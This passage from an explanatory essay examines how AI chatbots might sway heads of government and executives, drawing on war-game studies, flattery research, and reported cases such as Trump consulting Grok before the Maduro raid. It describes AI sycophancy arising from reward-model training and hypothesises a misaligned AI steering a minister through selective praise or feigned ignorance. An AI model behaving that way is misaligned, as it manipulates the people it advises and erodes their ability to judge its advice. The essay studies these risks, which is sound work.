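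The Korea Times reports a separate allegation that over-reliance on AI contributed to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that the two Democrats who wrote to President Trump about his use of chatbots cited the strike as an example of AI misuse, and gives the toll as 123 children. Even if the allegation is true, it concerns selecting targets rather than advising a leader on whether to fight.

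### Pressure without witnesses

AI could make pressure from above much easier to apply. We know about the pressure over Iraq because the people involved could resent it, remember it and write memoirs. A leader who gets an unwelcome answer from a chatbot can rephrase the question, and a sycophantic system may then give the answer the leader wants without anyone noticing the change. A log of the exchange could be better evidence than a memoir if officials kept it. But FedScoop reports that although the US National Archives tells agencies to keep AI exchanges they rely on for decisions, the agencies themselves judge when an exchange is more than a personal convenience.

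AI could also slant reports, as analysts have. CIA economists who opposed a wider war could influence the reports on one port, while a developer's choices or a misaligned model's aims could affect every report the model helps to write. Curveball had to convince German intelligence officers in person, but someone who wanted to mislead a chatbot that reads open sources might only need to publish something it would find. No public evidence suggests that this happened with the Chinese ship.

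### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which language models played the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each leader could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models safer and more helpful. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

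Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was generally restrained when a game had no fixed end and became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A leader who had tested it only without a deadline could badly misjudge how it would respond in an emergency.

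In both studies the models made the decisions rather than advising someone else. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, comes closer to advice because it asked seven models for recommendations in 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The same model could therefore give two governments different advice about the same dispute because of which countries they govern.

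A common objection is that games are weak evidence about real advice. A model may treat a crisis with a list of moves as a game to win, or as a story in which something dramatic should happen, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. People also behave differently in war games than in office, so the fair comparison is with people playing the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and differed in which individual actions they chose.

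The objection is strongest against using an escalation rate to predict a war. Real advice passes through staff and a leader who can reject it, and these experiments don't measure how often a leader would. They are better evidence that models differ from one another and that small changes in a question can change the answer, both of which a minister choosing between two systems would want to know.

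These studies also didn't set out to test the danger that Rovner describes, in which a leader has already promised the public a policy and wants support for it. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving a model the thin evidence available in 2000 about an unnamed country's weapons. In half the trials, they would also tell the model that the president asking the question has already announced that the weapons exist. If the model were more confident in those trials that the weapons exist, it would be bending its advice as critics say the agencies did, even without direct pressure from the White House.

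## Are powerful people easier to flatter?

The leaders who wanted firmer intelligence on Iraq had to ask for it, or at least hint. Many leaders hear what they want without asking or hinting, because the people around them benefit from saying it. High-status leaders attract more flattery than others. It is less clear whether each compliment works better on them, and several experiments suggest that power makes people harder to advise.

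### What flattery does to chief executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) surveyed chief executives of American public companies with sales above $100 million. Of the 1,350 approached in 2001, 572 replied and 451 remained in the final sample. The survey also asked 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these executives how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight when praising it, or had claimed to agree without fully agreeing. On average, they reported doing each between three and four times.

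The researchers measured overconfidence by having each executive rate his or her own strategic judgement on a scale running up to "perhaps the best", and comparing the answer with colleagues' ratings of the same person. They then tracked how much the company's spending patterns and mix of markets changed over the next two years.

Executives with prestigious board seats, elite degrees and club memberships received the most flattery, especially from people of lower standing. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident, and overconfident executives were less likely to change strategy when their companies fell behind competitors. Those companies then tended to keep doing badly. When a company was already performing poorly, one standard deviation more flattery raised the executive's estimated likelihood of dismissal by 64%.

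The flattered executives received as much bad news as the others. If flattery caused the harm, it probably changed how they interpreted the news, whereas a gatekeeper such as Sejanus controlled whether news reached the ruler at all.

This survey can't show that flattery caused the overconfidence, because nobody assigned flatterers to executives at random. An executive who already thinks highly of himself may attract compliments or punish dissent. Park and colleagues adjusted for earlier flattery and signs of narcissism, and for earlier overconfidence among the 313 executives who had supplied the data, and their results held. Some trait they didn't measure could still explain both flattery and overconfidence. They also measured overconfidence by assuming that colleagues judge an executive better than he judges himself. The simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was 0.24, so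 differences in flattery could account for only about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. The study compared chief executives only with one another, so it can't show whether they are more susceptible to flattery than people with less power.

### Why the same people ignore advice

Even if leaders are open to praise, they may not be easy to advise. In experiments with students, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found that feeling powerful made people less likely to take advice. In the first experiment, 107 students guessed the weights of people in photographs. Some then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, some about a time when someone had power over them, and the rest about a trip to the supermarket. They guessed again after seeing another person's estimates, which were within 5% of the truth. The students who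 had written about having power ignored the advice entirely in 66% of their judgements, compared with 34% for the supermarket group and 26% for those who had written about lacking power.

In a later experiment, some of the 199 participants learned that their adviser had scored in the top 5%, and others that their adviser was average. The adviser's expertise made no difference to the powerful group.

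| Share of judgements that ignored the advice | Average adviser | Expert adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who recalled lacking power | 31% | 7% |
| Participants who recalled having power | 53% | 56% |

Participants who recalled having power also felt more competitive when their adviser was an expert. Those who felt more competitive tended to be more confident, and more confident participants tended to use the advice less. In a final experiment, the researchers encouraged the powerful group to feel cooperative towards their advisers, and the group began to give experts' advice more weight than novices'.

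Recalling a moment of power for five minutes is a poor substitute for running a government. Another reason for caution is that Harvard later found that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, had committed misconduct in other papers. She denies it, and the findings did not concern this paper, but its results need independent support. Some comes from a separate team, cited by Tost and colleagues, which also found that power makes people take less advice and judge less accurately.

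Experienced officials seem to resist advice from machines as well as from people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public the same four questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Everyone answered, saw advice and answered again. The researchers measured the "weight on advice", which is how far each person moved towards the advice as a fraction of the gap between it and their first answer. Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 45% has a weight on advice of 0.25.

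The public gave more weight to advice when they believed an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave advice little weight whether or not they believed it came from an algorithm. When it did, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's, although ignoring the advice wasn't always a mistake. For example, one piece of advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, but the sanctions came just before the deadline.

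That experiment predates modern chatbots. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young members of the public in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. But they changed them nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, and whether it was human made no significant difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin credit the cadets' education, but the cadets had also got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to defer to anyone. They are also future second lieutenants, far junior to a president or the officers who advise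 one.

Confidence may explain why a leader might welcome praise but ignore advice. An expert's correction challenges her standing, while a compliment supports it. If the compliment also makes her more confident, she will give even less weight to the next correction. No study here measured both responses in the same leaders, so this link between the two sets of findings is plausible but not established.

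### Is there a disorder of power?

In a 2009 article in *Brain*, David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that power can cause a condition they called hubris syndrome, which leaders acquire in office and usually lose after leaving it. Its 14 symptoms include excessive confidence in one's own judgement and contpt for the advice of others. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including one of the five they considered unique to the syndrome. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they applied the diagnosis to George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

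Neither of the main diagnostic manuals in psychiatry includes the syndrome. Many of its symptoms already belong to narcissistic personality disorder, and psychiatrists normally expect a personality disorder to appear by early adulthood, well before most leaders take office. Owen and Davidson worked from public records and biographies, without examining the leaders. They also knew how each career had ended, and a prime minister who ignores her advisers looks resolute if she wins a war and ill if she loses it. Their description fits the evidence on power and confidence, but it doesn't show whether office changed these people or whether voters and parties chose people who were already like that.

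### How chatbots learn to agree

An AI system can learn to flatter from the way companies train it, without a courtier's motive of getting something in return. Developers typically show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose people compare two answers, one that corrects a user's mistake and one that agrees with it, and they prefer the agreeable answer 55 times out of 100 (an invented figure). The reward model will learn to score agreement slightly higher. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher, so it may end up agreeing far more than 55% of the time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic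 answer to a correct one, and that reward models sometimes score it higher.

OpenAI accidentally made this problem worse in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days after users complained of absurd praise. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. A ministry could make the same mistake on a small scale if it tried two AI systems and kept the one the minister enjoyed more.

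### Does an agreeable AI make decisions worse?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain these effects.

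A larger experiment points the other way. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave 1,500 people choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet on average it moved people away from that leaning, narrowing the gap between those who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, about 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen.

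This was probably because even a lopsided set of arguments included some that people hadn't considered. When the economists instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, the gap between people narrowed less, but it didn't end up wider than it would have been without the chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

The same paper includes one of the few comparisons of sycophancy across current models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. The chatbot used in the experiment was about as sycophantic as the average, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. These results are somewhat reassuring about the market, but they cover only a model's first reply, and a leader may talk to the same system for months.

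The two experiments are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a more critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with having no AI. A sycophantic chatbot can be better than none and still worse than a frank one. The experiments also involved different decisions, and most people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a stock-market forecast. The quarrel is probably the closer comparison for a minister defending a policy she announced on television.

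People may not mind being flattered even when they notice it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational and trustworthy. Donations did not differ between the groups, so this greater trust did not affect how much people gave.

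### From agreement to steering

Flattery that only confirms a leader's view doesn't steer the leader towards the adviser's own goals. A purely sycophantic system will praise a minister's prudence if she favours monthly inspections of a bridge, and her courage if she favours closing it. The outcome may be bad, but it isn't capture, because it follows her wishes. The developer may still gain even if it doesn't care what happens to the bridge, because a user who enjoys the praise keeps paying for the product.

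Selective flattery can steer a leader's decisions. An adviser who wants the bridge to stay open can praise the minister warmly whenever she leans that way and respond politely but flatly when she doesn't, without ever having to contradict her. He can also attach his own proposal to something she has already said, so that it seems to follow from her own good idea. This would avoid the competitive reaction that Tost and colleagues observed, since nobody appears to be correcting her. Park and colleagues describe a similar technique among senior managers, who disguise flattery as a request for the chief executive's advice.

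Flattery that only confirms a leader's views could make this easier. It gives her a reason to keep coming back, and if it also raises her confidence, she may listen less to officials who disagree. Human flatterers do get favours in return. Earlier studies by Westphal and Stern found that managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were more likely to win his recommendation for a seat on another company's board. But an executive gives up little by recommending someone, and he might lose a great deal by changing a policy. The enemy in Sobel's model had to give accurate advice for years to earn trust. A flatterer may earn it more easily, but a leader who relies on the system for approval could still reject the first suggestion she dislikes.

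*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that people with high perceived financial expertise accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give any. For everyone else, the estimated effect was negative. A misaligned AI might therefore gain an experienced minister's trust more effectively by occasionally admitting ignorance than by constant praise, and it would also look less like a flatterer.

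An outsider could exploit a sycophantic system without tampering with it or earning anyone's trust. Lee Jae Myung's critics accused him of asking Gemini a leading question, but an aide could also write such a question for a minister. If the aide gives the minister a prompt that begins "Explain why monthly inspections are the responsible choice", a sycophantic system will probably supply the reasons, and the minister may mistake them for a second opinion.

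## Which heads of government, ministers and legislators already consult AI?

Evidence of leaders' use of AI comes mostly from records requests, interviews and leaks, and its quality varies widely. A released log shows what a leader typed. A leader's own statement is good evidence that he uses AI, but he chooses which details to share. An official who was in the room can reveal what the leader would rather hide, though officials misremember and hold grudges. Writing style is the weakest evidence, because at best it suggests that somebody used a chatbot during drafting.

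### What a minister typed

Peter Kyle's case is the best documented. He was Britain's technology secretary when the magazine New Scientist obtained his ChatGPT prompts under freedom of information law in March 2025. His department released only those he had written as a minister. He had asked why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, according to Min's *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*

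New Scientist reported that ChatGPT answered the first question with a list of ten obstacles, including regulatory concerns and a lack of government support. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, could gain if a technology secretary concluded that regulation was holding businesses back. But a consultant would probably have given Kyle much the same list, and there is no evidence that he changed a policy because of ChatGPT's answer.

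In response to a later request, the same department said that neither Liz Kendall, who replaced Kyle in September 2025, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office, Tech.eu reports. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information. Private use can still influence a minister's work, so the department's answer depends partly on how it separates private from ministerial use.

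Ministers can also rely on AI without using a chatbot themselves, by reading material that officials have used AI to prepare. British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. According to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the government said that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about a second and a half per response, so the experts can only have checked the themes or a sample of the responses.

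### What leaders say about themselves

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat "quite often" for a second opinion. He said he asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not elected ChatGPT. His press secretary said Kristersson entered nothing sensitive and used the chatbots as a sounding board.

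Asking a sycophantic chatbot for the opposite view is a sensible precaution, because it will then raise objections to please the user. But Kristersson also said that his colleagues use AI in their everyday work. If the officials who gave him the first opinion had asked the same chatbot, his second opinion would be worth less than it seemed.

Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said on 19 November 2026 that he uses AI mostly for summaries on foreign policy and much more rarely for mathematics, his profession before politics. According to Cotidianul, he said the tool gathers and structures information he already knows. A reader who knows the facts is in a good position to notice a false one, but the order and emphasis of a summary can still influence him. Dan also said that the state can't put confidential material directly into commercial AI programs. If he follows that rule himself, his summaries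 leave out the most sensitive material a president reads.

Lee Jae Myung of South Korea has been unusually open about consulting AI. Before taking office he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. When he invited the heads of two investigative bodies to attend a Cabinet meeting, critics said that attending could compromise their independence. Lee posted an answer from Gemini on X in October 2026 to rebut them. He had therefore already taken a position and used Gemini's answer to defend it.

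The opposition lawmaker Na Kyung-won, who accused Lee of framing his question, had asked Gemini her own question. According to The Korea Times, she received a warning that the argument for letting the investigators attend could threaten their political neutrality. The two answers don't prove her charge, because chatbots can respond differently to identical questions. Anyone could test the charge by asking each question 20 times. If Lee's wording nearly always produced support and Na's nearly always produced a warning, the wording would explain the difference. If both produced a mixture, each politician may have published a convenient reply.

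Some leaders say much less. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked President Trump in 2026 how he used AI, he said, "I use AI. Yes, I do," and then, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." The reaction to Kristersson and Lee gives other leaders a reason to be equally guarded, so voluntary statements probably understate how much leaders use AI, especially for sensitive questions. Politicians who want to look modern may occasionally overstate their use.

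### Grok in the Oval Office

The most serious allegation about AI and a leader's decision concerns Trump and Venezuela. It first appeared in *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October 2026. The profile reported that Trump met Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, in the Oval Office in December 2025. An official who was present said that Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and his legacy. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) later repeated this account.

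Trump also asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the official, Grok called Maduro a repressive dictator whom Venezuelans strongly disliked, and predicted many would probably be glad to see him fall. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026, and crowds celebrated. Officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious".

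That one anonymous official is the only source for the description of the conversation. *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI incidents, notes that TIME's report included no response on the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Nobody has published a transcript, and we don't know what else Trump asked about Venezuela or whether Musk suggested any of the questions.

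Some retellings went further than TIME did. Truthout ran the headline *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion*, and a Bulgarian report, Dnes.bg's *След тайна среща с Мъск*, says TIME suggested that Grok may have convinced Trump to act. A more careful Romanian report based on the Spanish news agency EFE, Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, notes that nothing in TIME's account indicates that Grok directly recommended capturing Maduro.

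Trump was already putting heavy military pressure on Venezuela when he asked the question. American forces had been striking boats that his administration said were carrying drugs, and in December they began seizing oil tankers. IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* reports that the United States had also designated Maduro's government a terrorist organisation. Dnes.bg reports that officials were drafting plans for a transition in case Trump decided to remove Maduro. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that it had followed months of planning and rehearsal.

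Grok is therefore very unlikely to have given Trump the idea. It could still have affected his final approval, because a president can cancel an operation his generals have prepared, and a forecast of cheering crowds might make him less inclined to do so. No public evidence shows that this happened, and Trump might have given the same order without consulting Grok.

Grok's forecast was also easy. The opposition's tallies from Venezuela's 2024 election had shown Maduro losing by about two to one, so most analysts could have predicted that many people would celebrate. A president planning a raid also needs to know who would govern afterwards and whether the public mood would last. Truthout cites later polls that found Venezuelans deeply dissatisfied with Trump and the leaders he had backed. If the celebrations convinced Trump that Grok was ingenious, he made the same kind of mistake as Croesus,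 who trusted Delphi about a war because it had been right about a tortoise. The episode may therefore matter more for how far he trusts Grok's next answer than for what he did in January.

Musk's presence raises the question of whether Grok's developer gained. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats who wrote to Trump about the episode, note that Musk has large business interests in China, which supported Maduro. But an answer slanted to please China would have discouraged the raid. Grok's reply did match the opinion of Musk, its owner, who had quarrelled publicly with Maduro in 2024. But many people with no connection to Musk shared that opinion, so the match is weak evidence that anyone had slanted the reply.

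American forces also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude during the raid, though its exact role is unclear. The report concerns how the military carried out the operation and has no bearing on whether a chatbot influenced the president's choice.

### The letter and the reply

In a letter dated 28 October, Congressmen Raskin and Garcia asked Trump whether he had sought Grok's advice on his official duties (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They argued that any prompts he or his staff had written for those duties, and the chatbots' answers, belong to the United States and that the law requires the White House to keep them.

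They objected that Trump had consulted a chatbot, but not Congress, about Venezuela, although Congress has the constitutional power to declare war. They also worried about security and about developers' ability to manipulate a chatbot, citing changes Musk had ordered to Grok. They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November on ten topics. IBTimes UK reports that these included Trump's own use of chatbots and any use in front of outsiders such as Musk. MeriTalk adds that they wanted to know whether AI companies could keep White House prompts or train models on them.

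A White House official told reporters that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. But in April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, a position that opponents are contesting in federal court. If the administration accepts that opinion, it could believe the act doesn't require it to keep any chatbot exchanges.

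No fuller reply or briefing appears to have become public by the start of December. Raskin and Garcia couldn't compel one because they were in the minority. The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). A subpoena would help only if the exchanges still exist. Raskin has since told five federal agencies to preserve messages on apps such as Signal, which can delete them automatically, and asked the agencies to investigate whether officials have already destroyed some, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration use of encrypted messaging apps like Signal is scrutinized* (2026).

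### Who wrote the speech?

On 13 November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, apparently consulting ChatGPT on the way to Cardiff, where Burnham was due to address the Welsh Labour party. The Mail on Sunday published the photographs and said the aide wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive.

Downing Street confirmed that the aide had asked for feedback on a finished draft but said that nobody had used the suggestions. A spokesperson said that Burnham writes most of his own speeches, but the government didn't identify who had written this one, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). The government's statement is the only evidence that the feedback had no effect. Comparing the draft the aide uploaded with the speech Burnham gave would mostly settle whether it did.

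Legislators have been more open about drafting with AI. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of the British parliament, wrote in a newspaper column that he uses AI to write speeches. He said he chooses the subject and the evidence, then checks that the result fits what he wants to achieve. This means he sets the agenda, though the experiments on opinionated writing assistants suggest that a slanted tool might shift his views as he works. In Sweden the legislator Olle Thorell used ChatGPT to write 180 questions to ministers. Ministers have to answer such questions within a set time, so his critics complained that he was overloading ministers' staff. His questions affected how officials spent their time, whether or not any of them took advice from an AI.

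In the United States, a summary attached to an amendment to a defence bill included text that Claude had written. Representative Anna Paulina Luna's staff had left the text in by accident, and she defended their use of AI.

More often, researchers have to infer AI use from style. Tech.eu refers to an analysis that found British MPs were increasingly using ChatGPT for speeches, which led Narayan to urge them to stop. In September 2025 the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked colleagues in the Commons for opening with "I rise to speak", an American phrase that he blamed on ChatGPT.

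Analysts can turn a count of such phrases into an estimate. To take invented figures, suppose a phrase appeared in 2% of speeches before chatbots existed and appears in 5% now, and that chatbots put it in 12% of the speeches they draft. If nothing else has changed, chatbots drafted 30% of the current speeches, because 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 2% = 5%. But MPs also copy one another, so the true share could be far lower. After Tugendhat's joke, careful users would also delete the phrase, so the estimate would fall even if MPs used ChatGPT as much as before. The method can suggest a trend across a parliament, but it can't show whether a particular MP used AI, or whether the chatbot supplied the argument or only tidied the prose.

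### What the rules allow

In March 2026 the official in charge of the US Senate's computers approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for official work. His office wrote in a memo that Copilot could help draft documents, summarise information, prepare talking points and briefing material, and do research, according to Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools*, which relays a New York Times report. The memo doesn't show how many senators or staff use the tools.

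A 2024 Senate policy bars AI from decision-making. But the tasks listed in the memo include most of what the transport minister's AI system did before she signed to keep the bridge open. A rule that bars AI from a senator's decisions but lets it write the briefings still allows the main ways AI could influence those decisions.

Ireland has stricter rules about using AI to write documents. Ged Nash, a Labour member of the Irish parliament, asked ministers about their departments' use of AI, and The Irish Times compared the answers. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, said his department doesn't use AI to write speeches, social media posts or answers to parliamentary questions. The finance department says staff should not use it to write ministers' speeches or memos for the government. The foreign affairs and agriculture departments have similar bans.

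Other Irish departments allow more. The transport department lets staff use AI for first drafts of some official documents but not for answers to parliamentary questions. The enterprise department permits its use for initial drafts and for "supporting decision making", provided that staff make their own judgements and take full responsibility. These are stated policies, and nobody has published an audit of what staff do in practice.

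The Irish bans do more to protect what a department sends out than what a minister reads. The public expenditure department forbids AI-generated text in memos and speeches but allows AI for background research, and the social protection department is testing a tool that summarises content. An official could write every word of a memo herself but base it on material that an AI system selected.

Elsewhere, parliaments use AI to manage their paperwork. The Italian Senate uses it to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them quickly, but a distinctive proposal could lose its separate hearing if the system groups it with 50 others that it only resembles. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is introducing an internal chatbot and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT.

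### Albania's software minister

Albania's government presents its AI system, Diella, as holding an office, whereas the other systems assist people who do. Diella began as a virtual assistant on the website where Albanians obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would become the minister responsible for public procurement and would make government contracts free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella.

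An adviser can capture only someone who makes the decisions. If Diella itself awards contracts, Rama has delegated the decisions, and the danger is that someone has tampered with the system or trained it badly. If officials review its assessments and then sign the contracts, Diella is an adviser with a minister's title. The title doesn't show which of these happens, and it could make the officials harder to hold responsible.

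Rama's later plan is more relevant to capture, because his office would supply AI advisers to legislators who are supposed to hold him to account. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for the members of parliament in his Socialist Party. The assistants would follow debates, keep notes and suggest how members should respond.

### How often, for what, and with what effect?

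Nobody has measured how often leaders consult AI. Kristersson said "quite often", and Kristen Michal, the prime minister of Estonia, says he uses it regularly, which could mean twice a day or twice a month. Kyle's prompts show what he asked as a minister, but they are weak evidence of what other ministers do. The known cases also come almost entirely from democracies, where journalists can request records and opponents can embarrass a leader. A dictator who distrusts his ministers may have more reason to consult a chatbot and need not disclose it.

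Most of the leaders described here used AI for background reading, summaries or a second opinion, and their staff used it to improve drafts. Lee used it to support a position he had already taken. Only Trump, in his question about Venezuela, reportedly asked a chatbot about the consequences of a military operation he was about to order.

None of the cases shows that a leader changed a decision because of an AI system's answer, and capture would require this to happen regularly. This is only weak reassurance, because most of the evidence is about what leaders asked the AI, with almost none about what they would have done without it.

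The clearest example of AI affecting a leader's position comes from Estonia, and no adviser was involved. A member of the public built an AI tool that found errors in gambling legislation. The errors had let online casinos avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Michal then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Anyone could check the tool's findings against the legislation, but a president who asks AI how a foreign population will react to a raid can seldom check the answer so directly.

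## How far do executives and boards rely on AI?

A court can order a company to hand over its executives' chatbot messages, while ministers can often keep theirs private. A Delaware lawsuit revealed that Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean game publisher Krafton, used ChatGPT to look for a way to avoid paying up to $250 million.

### ChatGPT and the earn-out

In 2021 Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the video game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earn-out, a further payment that depended on the studio's revenue. The judge, Lori Will, writes in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026) that Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million. The payment would reach its $250 million limit at revenue of about $150 million. The contract let the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, decide when to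 release games, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August would lead to an earn-out of $191.8 million, about twice Krafton's estimate of the studio's value. Kim feared looking like a "pushover". On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that the company would probably owe the money even if it had cause to dismiss the three executives, and that dismissing them risked a lawsuit. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which also told him the earn-out would be hard to cancel.

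He kept looking for a way out. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he formed a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal over the earn-out or take control of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if there was no deal and passed its strategy to Richard Yoon, his head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month.

| What ChatGPT suggested | What Krafton did |
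|---|---|
| Tell fans repeatedly that quality and their trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's websites, falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
| Lock down publishing rights on Steam, an online games shop, and access to the code | Locked the studio out of Steam, so that it couldn't release the game |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of one founder's film projects |

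When talks stalled, Yoon wrote that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton sent the three executives dismissal letters on 1 July, accusing them of planning to release the game too early. After they sued, Krafton argued instead that they had concealed the founders' reduced roles and downloaded company files.

On 16 March 2026 Will ruled that these later reasons were pretexts and that Krafton had breached the contract. She restored Gill to his post and extended the earn-out deadline by 258 days, the time he had been out of the job. A Krafton spokesperson disagreed with the ruling, according to NDTV's *Gaming CEO Uses ChatGPT To Dodge $250 Million Payout*. On 1 July 2026 Krafton disclosed that it had settled the case, but did not give the terms. Gill stepped down again as part of the agreement, and the game's developers will receive much larger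 bonuses, according to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

### What ChatGPT added

CNA's *US court rules against S Korean gaming company* described the removal of Gill as part of a takeover plan "hatched by ChatGPT". This overstates ChatGPT's role, because Kim was already considering dismissals when he consulted it. NDTV wrote that Krafton had relied on AI-generated arguments instead of a traditional legal strategy, but Krafton's lawyers worked on the letter to the founders, and a large law firm defended the case. The ruling concerned a broken contract and would probably have been the same if a consultant had written the plan.

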